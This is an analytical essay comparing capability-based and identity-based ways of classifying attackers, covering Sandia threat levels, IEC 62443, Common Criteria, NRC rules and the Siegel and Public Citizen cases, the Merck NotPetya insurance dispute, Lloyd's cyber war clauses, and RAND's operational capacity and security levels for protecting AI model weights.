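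The matrix has no points, so strength in one attribute doesn't make up for weakness in another. Another Sandia team used it to study attacks on cargo shipments by listing the steps in an attack and comparing what each step requires with what a group has. The same method works for the USB drive. Before the leak, the attack needed an expert and a document from inside the company. A Level 4 group has high computer knowledge and some ability to place people inside, so it might succeed. A Level 7 group may have years to spend, but it has neither that knowledge nor that ability, so the extra time doesn't help.

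Many attackers don't match any of the eight fixed profiles. Duggan and colleagues assumed that lone attackers and very small groups would not have high intensity, because they were unlikely to sacrifice themselves. Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, prepared alone for years and was willing to go to prison or die. The only levels for such small groups are 6 and 8, and both would understate his commitment and time.

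This assumption also conflicts with the Sandia researchers' claim that no attribute inherently depends on another. They based the matrix on professional judgement rather than quantitative data and checked it against a few past cases.

One of these was Joseph Konopka, an American who called himself "Dr. Chaos" and recruited followers in an online chat room. His group reportedly vandalised targets including power substations and communications equipment, causing about $3 million of damage. Konopka was rated Level 6. Vandals who felled trees onto power lines in West Virginia in 2006 were placed in the lowest levels, although they cut off thousands of customers. The levels do not predict damage, because a Level 8 group can achieve the same as a Level 1 group if it is lucky or the target is unprotected.

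### Why Sandia stopped using names

Sandia's red team previously sorted outside attackers into "Foreign Intelligence", "Hackers", "Hacker Coalitions", "Cyber Terrorist" and "Organized Crime". Sandia's *Red Team Metrics* (2008) says that the lab's newer models focus on threat levels instead of adversary names.

Duggan and colleagues left out the names of organisations for several reasons besides the need for secrecy. A name brings assumptions from the media and personal opinion. It also draws attention to the "threat of the day", so defenders may neglect groups that are not in the news. And there were too many groups for defenders to study each one and build defences against it.

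The first two reasons apply equally to a general word like "terrorist". In the years after September 11, 2001, the word probably made many American readers think of al-Qaeda, which had a lot of money and members willing to die but was not known for its computer skills. Most of the earlier research on attackers' attributes that the Sandia team consulted dealt only with terrorists. A power company that relied on that research might have prepared for bombs and overlooked Konopka.

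### The four levels of IEC 62443

IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems such as those in factories and power stations, also defines levels without naming particular attackers. Level 1 means protection against casual or accidental violations. Level 2 covers deliberate attacks by simple means, with low resources, general skills and low motivation. Level 3 covers sophisticated means, moderate resources, skills specific to industrial control systems and moderate motivation. Level 4 covers the same means and skills as Level 3, but with extended resources and high motivation.

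These attributes mostly rise together, so a highly skilled attacker with no money has no obvious level. The definitions also don't say how much money or equipment counts as "moderate" or "extended". They explicitly include motivation, which is hard to test. A laboratory can hire a more skilled tester, but it isn't clear how it would hire one as motivated as someone who has a grudge against the factory's owner.

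The standard abbreviates these levels as SL1 to SL4. RAND uses SL1 to SL5 for its own levels, which are defined differently and concern the security of AI model weights. SL3 therefore means something different for a factory than for an AI company, so anyone who uses the abbreviation should say whose levels they mean.

### What a laboratory can test and what it misses

The main advantage of attack potential is that a laboratory can disprove a claim by finding one successful attack with a low enough score. Confirming a claim is harder because there may be attacks the evaluator didn't think of. Scores near the top of the scale also depend more on estimates, since a laboratory can hardly spend seven months on every attack that might take that long. The manual accepts that evaluators will often estimate what an attack requires instead of carrying it out in full. Sandia's levels are harder to test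 directly because nobody can hire a Level 1 group, but Sandia meant them mainly to help the government tell power companies about threats.

In the Common Criteria manual, attack potential depends on expertise, resources and motivation, but the scoring table has no points for motivation. Developers consider motivation earlier, when they decide which level to aim for, because the more someone wants what the product protects, the more skill and equipment that person is likely to acquire. This seems sensible, since motivation alone doesn't get an attacker past a product's defenses.

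Motivation can affect the score in ways the table doesn't account for. The points for access partly reflect the risk of detection, which matters much less to someone willing to go to prison. Sandia's intensity attribute includes this willingness, but not the group's goals.

Neither Common Criteria nor Sandia deals well with coercion. Common Criteria gives an attack 11 points if it needs information that only a few people know, however easily those people could be coerced. For a gang prepared to threaten an engineer's family, that information may be easier to get than an expert. The gang could also threaten the owner of the USB drive into handing over the password, and no test of the drive would reveal that. Sandia's access attribute includes blackmail and coercion as ways into a restricted system, but its knowledge attribute excludes expertise from outside the group, so a group that kidnaps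 an expert stays at the same level.

Attackers can also combine weaknesses. According to the manual, several vulnerabilities that each seem hard to exploit may together justify a lower rating, because one can make another easier to use. Evaluators have to look for such combinations themselves, and the manual has no formula for scoring them. Unlike the Defense Science Board's tiers, Sandia's matrix doesn't reflect how many operations a group can run at once.

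Repeating an attack also usually takes less effort than inventing it. After the leak, the attack on the USB drive scored 15, but that included the expert's three weeks of work. The manual assumes that finding a vulnerability produces step-by-step instructions that work on other copies of the product. If the expert publishes those instructions and a layman can follow them in an afternoon, the attack needs only the power-analysis equipment (4) and brief access to a drive (1). Its score drops to 5, low enough to fail the drive at every level.

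## Exclusions that name an enemy: nuclear regulation and cyber insurance

Common Criteria and Sandia grade attacks and attackers without saying who the attackers are. US nuclear regulators and commercial insurers have used exclusions that depend on who the attacker is, and people have gone to court over what those exclusions mean.

### Two rules for one reactor

A company that wants to build a nuclear reactor in the US has to deal with two federal rules about attackers. The first, 10 CFR 50.13, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*, is an exclusion. Under it, the company need not add design features specifically to protect against attacks by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". The rule doesn't specify a number of people, type of weapon or budget.

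The second rule, 10 CFR 73.1 (*Purpose and scope*), sets out design basis threats, which describe the attackers that a plant's security must be able to handle. These attackers have military training, automatic weapons with silencers, explosives and enough knowledge to find the equipment that matters. They are willing to "kill or be killed". They may attack as one group, as several groups or as individuals using separate entrances, and an insider may give them information, disable alarms or join the fighting. The threats also include truck bombs, boat bombs and cyber attacks. The rule does not specify who the attackers are or what cause they serve.

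The public rule also leaves out the number of attackers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, keeps that number and the size of the bombs secret so that attackers can't plan around them. When the NRC last made major changes to the rule (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2007), some members of the public wanted plants to prepare for 19 attackers, the number of hijackers on September 11, 2001. The NRC replied that one official report had treated that day as four separate hijackings, although the FBI had counted it as a single act by four teams. It set its own number partly by analysing group sizes in hundreds of terrorist attacks. Plants know the number, but people who live nearby can't check whether it is high enough.

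The two rules can apply to the same people. Commandos from a hostile country might have the training and weapons that 73.1 describes, and they would also be enemies under 50.13. A barrier that stops a truck will stop it whether the driver is a foreign soldier or a local extremist, so an engineer can't build a plant that resists only one of them.

### Cuba, truck bombs and airliners

The exclusion dates from a dispute over two reactors that Florida Power & Light applied to build in 1966 at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident who acted as his own lawyer, wanted the regulator to consider a bombing attack from Cuba at any time during the reactors' working life, which he expected to last until 2011. The Atomic Energy Commission, which was then the regulator, refused, and in 1967 it made its existing practice a rule, 50.13.

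The D.C. Circuit's *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968) records the Commission's three reasons for excluding enemy attacks: civilian companies could neither predict how an enemy would attack nor design defences against it, the country traditionally left that job to the military, and much of the relevant information was secret. The court upheld the rule, accepting that civilian nuclear power would be impossible if every applicant had to show that a plant could withstand whatever a foreign enemy might use against it. Applicants still had to show that the plant was secure against their own "treachery, negligence, or incapacity".

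These reasons fit a foreign government with bombers and missiles, but the exclusion also covers any "other person" who is an enemy. That became a problem once the regulator started to worry about terrorists. The NRC, which took over from the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote its first design basis threat in 1977, covering people with hand-held weapons and possibly inside information. In 1994, after an intrusion at a nuclear plant and the 1993 truck bombing of the World Trade Center, the NRC added vehicle bombs to the threat. The nuclear industry objected that 50.13 excused it from defending against such attacks. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), the NRC answered that installing a vehicle barrier was much more practical than stopping a missile.

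That answer concerned the bomber's method, not whether the bomber was an enemy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was more explicit in 2007, when some commenters asked about organisations like al-Qaeda, which seemed to fit its earlier description of an enemy. It replied that the design basis threat (DBT) "does not focus on the identity, sponsorship, or nationality of the adversaries". An attacking force that exceeds the threat is "beyond-DBT", whether or not it is also an enemy of the state.

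The NRC set the limit at the largest adversary that a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend against, so the limit depends on the defender as much as the attacker. The law restricts the weapons that private guards may carry, so the NRC thought it unreasonable to include attacks that only military weapons could stop. Congress had recently let the NRC authorise better weapons for guards, and the NRC said that such improvements could justify a higher limit. A plant might then have to withstand a stronger force even if attackers had not changed.

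The September 11 attacks showed that a non-state group could do the kind of damage people associated with missiles. The NRC nevertheless left aircraft attacks out of the design basis threat, because shooting down an airliner requires weapons that belong to the Department of Defense. About 820 comments asked for barriers such as a "beamhenge", a ring of steel beams and cables around the plant. The NRC rejected the idea, relying on other agencies to prevent hijackings and on measures inside the plants to limit the damage from a crash.

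Public Citizen, a campaign group, and other parties, including the State of New York, challenged this decision. The Ninth Circuit upheld it by two votes to one. The majority compared a hijacked airliner to a missile. Guards can fight people who drive through a gate, but after a crash there are no attackers left to fight. The reasoning behind 50.13 therefore applied to terrorists in an aircraft as well as to a foreign air force.

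Under this approach, a plant has to defend against an al-Qaeda attack by truck but not by airliner. Naming the attacker isn't enough to make this distinction, because the attackers are the same in both cases.

Judge Sidney Thomas, who dissented on this point, asked why the NRC required barriers against truck bombs but would not even consider them against aircraft. The NRC had also failed to discuss several studies which found that some plants might not withstand a crash. The objection is a good one, because a steel barrier works without guards and breaks no law on private weapons. The majority replied that the NRC considered barriers only after deciding that guards could engage a type of attack, and that it had added the 1994 barriers as an extra precaution. In 2009 the NRC told designers of new reactors to assess the impact of a large airliner, although it still treated a crash as beyond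 the design basis and had excluded such an attack from the threat that guards must meet.

The majority also said that the very broad permission regulators had under Siegel to ignore enemy attacks would not apply today, because the NRC had written its own design basis threats and Congress had told it to consider terrorism. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Attacks and destructive acts* still repeats the exclusion almost word for word, in a newer set of licensing rules in force in 2026.

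### NotPetya and Merck

Insurers exclude war from many policies, and the NotPetya cyberattack tested whether those exclusions covered malware. The attackers had got into the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that companies used to send tax data to the Ukrainian government. On 27 June 2017 the malware reached the American drug company Merck through a server in its Ukrainian office. It encrypted files and demanded a ransom, but left infected machines unusable. It hit about 10,000 of Merck's machines in 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in total. It also spread to at least 64 countries, including Russia, where the oil company Rosneft was among its victims.

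Merck put its losses at more than $1.4 billion, according to the ABA Journal's *'Warlike action' exclusion didn't protect insurers from Merck's cyberattack claim*. Its 26 property policies together paid up to $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible. According to the New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division's *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), the policies covered "all risks", including the destruction of data, but excluded "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agents.

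Merck sued in August 2018. Later that month, nearly 14 months after the attack, most of the insurers refused to pay. Their consultant, Kroll, had concluded that people working for Russia were very likely behind NotPetya. Merck disputed this. Many insurers later settled, leaving eight in the appeal and $699,475,000 in dispute.

The insurers argued that "hostile" applied to any government action that showed ill will or a desire to harm. On that reading, Merck would have been covered if a criminal gang had released NotPetya, but not if the Russian government had released the same code and destroyed the same machines.

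The trial court rejected this argument on 6 December 2021. It reasoned that the insurers knew that both private groups and states carried out cyberattacks, yet had kept virtually the same wording for many years. Merck could therefore expect the exclusion to apply only to traditional warfare. The Appellate Division agreed on 1 May 2023. It held that the exclusion required military action and did not apply to an attack on an accounting-software company and its civilian customers, whether a private actor or a government was responsible. Neither court had to decide who released NotPetya.

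The insurers lost partly because an insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies, and New Jersey courts interpret exclusions narrowly. A clause that plainly excluded cyberattacks by states might have succeeded. The court declined to say which cyberattacks the old wording could cover. The remaining insurers appealed to the New Jersey Supreme Court, where business groups supported Merck in the National Association of Manufacturers' *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2023). The parties settled before that court could interpret the exclusion.

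Earlier cases had dealt with non-state groups that used violence on a military scale. In one, a federal appeals court held in 2019 that war exclusions did not apply to losses from rockets that Hamas fired from Gaza into Israel, because Hamas was not acting as a sovereign government. The ruling depended on who launched the rockets, although they would have done the same damage if an army had fired them. The nuclear regulator, by contrast, treated a terrorist's airliner like a missile because of what it could do.

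### What Lloyd's required

Lloyd's of London is a market where groups of investors, called syndicates, sell insurance. In August 2022, while the Merck appeal was pending, Lloyd's told syndicates to add exclusions for state-backed attacks to their standalone cyber policies. The requirement applied to policies that began or renewed from 31 March 2023, according to the Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber War & Cyber Operation Clauses Updated* (2023). The Association, which represents the market's underwriters, published model clauses that syndicates could use or alter.

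Lloyd's allowed syndicates to exclude different attacks. In *State backed cyber attack wordings* (2024), Lloyd's chief underwriting officer, Rachel Turk, sorted the clauses into types. The table lists the five types that describe what a policy excludes.

| Type | What the clause excludes |
|---|---|
| 1 | All state-backed cyberattacks, in war or peace |
| 2 | State-backed attacks that are part of a war, and others that significantly impair a state |
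| 3 | As Type 2, except that attacks outside war remain covered where they cause losses outside the impaired state |
| 4 | As Type 3, except that attacks in a war remain covered outside the warring states (not allowed in new or renewed policies since January 2025) |
| 5 | As Type 2 or 3, but with impairment judged by whether a state responds with force and how widely infrastructure suffers |

Type 1 depends almost entirely on the attacker's identity. Its model clause, the Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1*, excludes losses from war and from any "cyber operation", with no minimum level of harm. The other types also depend on severity. The association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, from January 2023, excludes losses from operations that have a "major detrimental impact" on a state's security or defence, or on its functioning through the loss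 of an essential service such as hospitals, banks or utilities.

Even when the harm is severe, these clauses depend on who the attacker is. Under the fourth model clause, an attack counts as a cyber operation only if a state carries it out, directs it or controls it. (How much state involvement is enough is a separate question.) If a criminal gang acting alone shut down a country's hospitals and banks, the clause's exclusion for severe harm would not apply and the victims would still have cover, even if the gang had a state's means and did as much damage as a foreign intelligence service could.

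Turk concedes that state-backed attacks are not the only source of systemic risk (the risk of losses across much of the market at once), and that some of them don't create it. The bulletin singles out state-backed attacks because states may attack to disrupt other states, and so may design their attacks to cause widespread failures. This is a reason to think state attacks are more dangerous on average, but an insurer can't use it to determine whether a particular attack was one of the dangerous ones. That is presumably why most of the clause types also depend on the attack's effects.

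Suppose Merck's policies had contained the fourth model clause, and everyone agreed that Russia had released NotPetya. If the attack had badly disrupted an essential service in Ukraine, Merck would have lost cover for its computers there. It would have kept cover for its computers in New Jersey unless the US had suffered similar disruption. The clause would also have excluded the losses in both places if NotPetya was part of the armed conflict between Russia and Ukraine, as the insurers could have argued. Under the first model clause, Merck would have lost cover everywhere, and the insurers would not have needed to show disruption to an essential service or a link to war. If a gang had acted alone and outside any war, neither clause would have excluded the losses.

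An earlier version, the Lloyd's Market Association's *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* from November 2021, named countries. It had a separate exclusion for retaliatory cyber operations between "specified states" that seriously harmed at least two of them. The specified states were China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, the UK and the US. An exchange between the US and Iran would not have counted under that part of the clause, however much damage it did, because Iran was not on the list. The 2023 version dropped the list.

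Even the word "state" can be hard to apply. The Lloyd's Market Association explains that the second, third and fourth clauses are not meant to exclude a cyber operation by one part of a state against another, except in an armed conflict or the immediate preparation for one. If two governments claim the same region and one attacks its power grid, the insurer may first have to decide which government the region belongs to. The Association recommends that underwriters get legal advice where sovereignty is disputed.

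No court ruling has settled how well the new clauses work, and the Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber war clauses* does not advise on whether any of them will be effective. Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* reports that many exclusions outside Lloyd's are still identical or close to wording that insurers have used since before the Second World War. Some insurers that use this wording could therefore face a repeat of the Merck dispute.

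### Why name an enemy at all

The best argument for an identity label is that governments have legal powers that companies lack. A power company can't buy air-defence missiles, bomb a launch site or negotiate a ceasefire, and the NRC can't order the army to guard a reactor. If another country attacks, the government has to decide how to respond for reactors, hospitals and banks alike. The Atomic Energy Commission called the danger "a risk that is shared by the nation as a whole". The Defense Science Board's distinction between attackers to defend against and attackers to deter relies on a similar difference.

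With a label, rule writers also don't have to predict an attacker's methods. In 1967 the Commission could say that defending against a hostile government was the military's job, whatever weapons that government acquired. Nobody at the time could have listed the weapons Cuba might have in 2011, the last year in Siegel's forecast. A list of capabilities would have needed regular revision, and the NRC has had to revise its design basis threat several times.

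These arguments justify a narrower exclusion than the one in 50.13. A plant's guards can lawfully fight four people with rifles, even if an enemy state sent them, but the guards can't shoot down an airliner, which a terrorist group could use. If the exclusion exists because private guards lack certain weapons, it should cover the attacks they would need those weapons to stop. This is roughly how the NRC defined the limit of its design basis threat. The attacker's identity matters more for responses such as sanctions, prosecution or a military strike, because a government has to know whom to punish.

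The timing also matters. A plant's designers use the description before any attack, and the NRC can stage mock attacks to test whether the guards can stop a force with the stated training and weapons. Neither requires identifying a real attacker. An insurer applies its exclusion after the damage, when there may be little evidence of who the attacker was.

### Waiting for attribution

The 2021 clause relied mainly on governments to attribute attacks. The primary factor was whether the government of the country containing the affected computer blamed another state. While that government was deciding, the insurer could rely on a reasonable inference that a state was responsible, and the Lloyd's Market Association specified that "during this period no loss shall be paid". If the government took an unreasonable length of time, never attributed the attack or declared that it couldn't, the insurer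 had to prove attribution with other evidence. The clause did not define an unreasonable length of time. Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023) requires the same of the insurer when a government is slow, silent or unable to decide.

A company whose factory computers had been disabled could therefore have waited months for a decision that had little to do with its losses. A government might suspect another state but stay silent to protect its sources or avoid a confrontation. If an attack like NotPetya hit a multinational's computers in dozens of countries, one government might blame Russia while another said nothing. Under the 2021 clause, identical damage from the same malware could then have led to different evidence and waiting times in each country.

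The Lloyd's Market Association's 2023 version no longer gives priority to a government's attribution or suspends payment until there is one. Instead, the insurer and the customer must consider whatever "objectively reasonable evidence" is available to them, which may include a government's attribution. The two sides can still disagree about the evidence, and a court might have to decide who was responsible for the attack, a question the Merck courts could avoid. The Association also published versions without any attribution provisions. To use them, syndicates need Lloyd's agreement and must either show that they have settled attribution with the customer in some other way or explain why they don't need to.

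Sometimes the evidence will never be good enough to attribute an attack to a state. The insurer has the burden of proof, so it would then have to pay as if no state had been involved. The exclusion will apply to a careless intelligence service that leaves its tools and servers exposed, but may not apply to a more skilled one that passes for a criminal gang, so insurers could end up covering attacks by the most capable states.

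## RAND's five operational capacity levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, classifies attacks by the resources behind them, whereas insurers' exclusions depend on who the attacker is. It defines five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, based on the people, skill, time, money, infrastructure and access available for an attack. Each has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, meant to stop attacks of that capacity.

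AI companies had begun to publish policies promising stronger security for more dangerous models. These policies often named the attackers they were meant to stop, but according to RAND they did not yet include concrete plans for doing so. RAND also wanted policymakers and other outsiders to be able to judge what a company's precautions would achieve.

### The definitions

Each definition sets a rough upper limit. For example, an operation fits OC2 if it is too capable for OC1 and is comparable to, or less capable than, the operation described in OC2's definition.

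| Level and title | People and skill | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional skill in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None beforehand |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person with broad ability in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure; no access to the target |
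| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats (teams) | Ten experienced security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure for cyberattacks; no access to the target |
| OC3 (insiders) | Far less skill than the team | Not specified | Far less than the team | Significant access to sensitive resources, such as a senior researcher has |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in several fields, such as hacking, recruiting spies and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
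| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people in such fields, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades; the same state resources |

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints these definitions and applies them to a different target, the research ideas behind AI models.

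### How much work each level represents

RAND doesn't total the labour at each level, but a rough calculation shows how uneven the steps between levels are. Suppose that "several" means four, that OC5's "years" means three, and that everyone works full time, with 5 working days in a week, 21 in a month and 250 in a year.

| Level | Person-days | Increase over the level below | Budget | Increase over the level below |
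|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 4 | – | $1,000 | – |
| OC2 | 20 | 5 times | $10,000 | 10 times |
| OC3 (teams) | 840 | 42 times | $1 million | 100 times |
| OC4 | 25,000 | 30 times | $10 million | 10 times |
| OC5 | 750,000 | 30 times | $1 billion | 100 times |

The exact totals depend on the assumptions, but the pattern is fairly robust. If "several" can mean anything from three to six and "years" anything from two to five, the first step is still tenfold at most, and each of the others is at least about twentyfold. (The totals count only human labour, some of which AI could now do.)

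RAND doesn't specify in its definitions whether the budget includes pay. If it does, an OC4 operation has $100,000 per person per year, about a third of what an OC3 or OC5 operation has. That would leave little for new tools, so the operation would have to rely on what its institution already owned.

Many attackers fall between levels. Thirty professionals working for a year put in 7,500 person-days, about nine times the total for an OC3 team but less than a third of the total for OC4. RAND advises readers to choose the category that fits best and adjust for the differences. As with Sandia's levels, rounding down is risky for a security claim. If a company counted this team as OC3, its claim about OC3 attackers would cover a team with nine times the labour it had planned for.

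### Titles that are only examples

RAND gives each level a title as an intuitive example of who might belong there, but the level's definition takes precedence. A cybercrime syndicate with 100 specialists who spend a year on one target is well above OC3. An experienced hacker who sends the same attack to thousands of strangers counts as OC1, and a capable group counts as OC2 when it puts little effort into a target. The most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they give only a handful of operations the priority that defines OC5.

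A level therefore describes an operation, and the same organisation can appear at several levels. A gang acting as a state's proxy moves up the scale when it uses the state's tools and specialists.

The top two definitions mention states, but they treat a state's advantages as resources. A gang whose government refuses to prosecute it, for example, has something like legal cover. The Defense Science Board's Tier V, by contrast, includes only states. A private group with 100 specialists, $10 million and no government protection would not match OC4 exactly, but it would still belong there because the definition is an upper limit and the group is too capable for OC3.

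As with the Board's tiers, a company could blame a breach on attackers above the level it had claimed to withstand. The victim usually can't see how many people worked on an attack or for how long, so nobody outside the operation could easily disprove this. If the company had claimed to withstand OC3, a fairer test would be whether ten professionals with $1 million could have carried out the same attack.

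### Gangs and insiders on one level

A ten-person criminal team and a disgruntled researcher can't be ranked on capability alone. The team has money, skill and months to work, but it starts outside the company, while the researcher may have only access to the model.

RAND puts both in OC3 because robust defences against them require comparable investment, although the specific measures only partly overlap. It therefore groups these attackers by the cost of defending against them, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set its limit by what private guards could handle. SL3 includes the measures needed against both.

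An engineer who can copy the weights in an afternoon, with no budget and no hacking skill, is weaker than an OC1 attacker in every respect except access. The engineer still counts as OC3, so a company's claim to meet only SL2 doesn't cover them. RAND acknowledges that SL2 does not cover insiders and calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A customer who reads "secure up to OC2" might not realise that the claim excludes an insider with so little skill and money.

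In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, one of the report's authors, doubted that the head of any leading AI company has 50 employees who they can be 98% sure wouldn't steal the weights. If a company did trust 50 employees to that degree and let each of them copy the weights, the chance that none would leak them is 0.98^50, or about 36%, assuming they decide independently. With ten such employees, it would be about 82%. Giving fewer people access also helps against a gang, since there are fewer accounts to hijack, but it doesn't fix a flaw in the software that guards the weights.

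RAND also treats each level as including all the capacities of the levels below it. OC4's definition doesn't mention access to the target company, but under this rule an OC4 operation has whatever access a senior researcher has. In practice, the researcher already has that access, while an intelligence agency would have to recruit the researcher first. RAND estimates that an OC4 operation has a 60–80% chance of success through bribes or cooperation at an average technology company, and a 40–60% chance through placing its own candidate in a job there.

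So the rule is partly a stipulation, but it helps people who rely on a claim. If a company promises to withstand OC4, its promise covers an employee acting alone, which a promise to withstand "foreign intelligence services" would not.

### How experts scored 38 ways to attack

RAND interviewed 32 experts to work out which defences each level needs. Fourteen worked at leading AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff. Six worked on information security for governments, six were prominent in the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at leading AI organisations, and two specialised in insider threats.

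RAND also listed 38 attack vectors, or methods that could bring an attacker closer to the weights, ranging from password guessing to military takeover. It included a vector if it found evidence of a successful real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely, or if several experts reported attacks that were not public.

The experts estimated how likely a single operation at each level was to succeed with each vector. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%. RAND calls the scores a "center of mass" of the experts' opinions. They are not exact averages, and most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors.

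The experts assumed that the target was an average technology company with only the widely available protections of SL1. For vectors that bypass a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, they assumed that the company also had that defence. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, and a theft may need several successes in a row.

The scores also reflect whether attackers would be willing to go ahead, given the cost and risk. Military takeover scores only 2 at OC5, although the most capable states could surely seize an office building by force.

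Some of the OC3 scores are hard to interpret. RAND says that each score represents whichever attacker in the category is best at that attack, but a note to the scores describes an arbitrary attacker in the category. On the first reading, the OC3 scores together describe an attacker with both a gang's tools and an employee's login, who may not exist. The score of 1 for armed break-ins is also surprising on that reading, because OC3 includes well-resourced terrorist organisations, and US nuclear plants have to prepare for terrorists with automatic weapons. The score is probably low because the definition counts only security professionals, not gunmen.

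### Which attacks only states can manage

RAND first assigned defences against each attack vector to the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 for it. Bribery, for example, scores 1 at OC1 and OC2 but 4 at OC3, so defences against it begin at SL3. Under this rule, defences begin at SL1 for 10 of the 38 vectors, SL2 for 5, SL3 for 14, SL4 for 8 and SL5 for 1. RAND then revised the lists of defences with its experts, partly to add backups.

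According to RAND, eight attack vectors are likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Nine vectors fit that description in its scores. RAND may have left out military takeover, the only one of the nine that also scores 1 at OC4.

| Vector | What the attacker does | OC4 score | OC5 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional backdoors | Plants a hidden weakness in a security product or standard | 2 | 2 |
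| Model extraction | Works out weights from the model's answers to many queries | 2 | 3 |
| Side-channel attacks | Infers secrets from physical signals, such as a machine's power use | 2 | 3 |
| Penetration of hardware security | Breaks into a protected device | 2 | 3 |
| Evasion of physical access controls | Gets past locks, badges and guards | 3 | 5 |
| Armed break-in | Enters by force | 2 | 4 |
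| Candidate placement | Trains an agent whom the company then hires | 3 | 5 |
| Organisational leverage | Uses an investment or legal pressure to force access | 3 | 5 |
| Military takeover | Seizes the site with troops | 1 | 2 |

Six of the nine involve physical access or pressure on people and institutions. In these estimates, such abilities separate states from criminals more than computer skill does. OC3 attackers already score 4 for finding and using a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

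The scores also differ from the Defense Science Board's view that corrupting products before delivery takes a state. Attacks through the services and equipment that a company uses score 4 at OC3, and even a lone professional at OC2 scores 2. (This vector is broader than the Board's, because it includes hacking a software supplier as well as altering hardware.)

An OC5 operation involves about 30 times as much labour as an OC4 operation, but only one vector first becomes feasible at OC5. The extra resources mostly make already feasible attacks more likely to succeed, and the number of vectors with a score of 5 rises from 9 at OC4 to 20 at OC5. The scoring rule alone would therefore make SL5 almost the same as SL4, so the much heavier demands of SL5 must come mainly from the experts' judgement.

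The cut-off for "infeasible" is also generous, since a score of 1 allows up to a 20% chance of success. If 20 amateurs each had an independent 5% chance of succeeding with some vector, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 64%. RAND warns that many attempts raise the overall likelihood, but its rule uses the chance for a single operation. Using a single-operation chance matters most at the bottom of the scale, where attackers are numerous.

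### What each security level promises

"SL3" can mean either a result or a list of security measures. RAND defines the level by its result, which is that the system can likely stop OC3 attackers. It also gives each level a benchmark, a list of measures that experts think are the minimum needed for that result. A company might complete the list and still have its weights stolen, or get the same protection in another way, so a company that claims SL3 should say which meaning it intends. An auditor can check the list, but RAND did not intend the benchmarks as a complete standard or a compliance regime.

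The benchmarks are cumulative. SL1 relies mostly on good commercial products and habits, such as multifactor authentication. At SL2 the weights stay on servers, not laptops, and outsiders review the company's security. SL3 adds a programme against insider threats and software that lets staff use the weights but makes them hard to copy. At SL4 hardware limits how fast data can leave the system that stores the weights. At SL5 the stored weights sit on a completely isolated network. SL3 has two independent layers of security, SL4 has four and SL5 has eight, while the labour available to the attacker grows about thirtyfold at each step.

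RAND makes weaker claims about the two highest levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateur attempts, and an SL3 system can likely thwart criminal syndicates or insiders. An SL4 system can likely thwart only "most" standard operations by leading institutions. RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations.

The word "most" matters against a persistent attacker. Suppose a company's SL4 system stops nine in ten standard operations. A state that can run more than 100 a year might aim seven of them at that company. If each had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one would probably succeed. The company's claim would still be true, because SL4 only requires stopping most standard operations.

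The SL5 wording is weaker still because it concerns what somebody could plausibly claim. A single theft would not disprove it, and it is hard to think of a test that would. RAND was open about the reason. In 2024 it judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from the national security community.

The levels also leave out the intelligence services of a company's own country, an omission RAND barely mentions. Most of RAND's analysis of states assumes that a foreign country is trying to copy the weights in secret. A company will find it much harder to protect its weights if its own country's services have a history of using state power at home. Those services might have the same staff and budget as a foreign agency, but they could also send the police or demand access by law. A count of people and dollars doesn't capture how an agency's power over a company depends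 on where the company is.

### Where the experts disagreed

RAND's experts largely agreed about the weaker attackers, OC1 to OC3, but their estimates for OC4 and OC5 varied much more. They also agreed more about ordinary hacking than about spies, break-ins and tampering with suppliers. They differed particularly over side-channel attacks and access to large numbers of zero-days.

They disagreed about defences in the same way. They largely accepted the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3. Above that, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A benchmark between these positions is a compromise that neither group believes in, because the first would see SL5 as a waste of money and the second would think it gives a false sense of security.

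One dispute was about how many people should have access to the weights. Some experts insisted that the number had to fall drastically, perhaps to the low tens, while others considered that unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The most controversial measures were generally those that would slow research. Companies have an obvious interest in that question, and almost half of the experts worked for them, though RAND doesn't report which experts took which side.

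The evidence about strong attackers is also poor. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. An estimate based on publicly known attacks would therefore be too low. But experts who rely on secret cases can't show them to sceptical colleagues, so more discussion may not resolve the disagreement.

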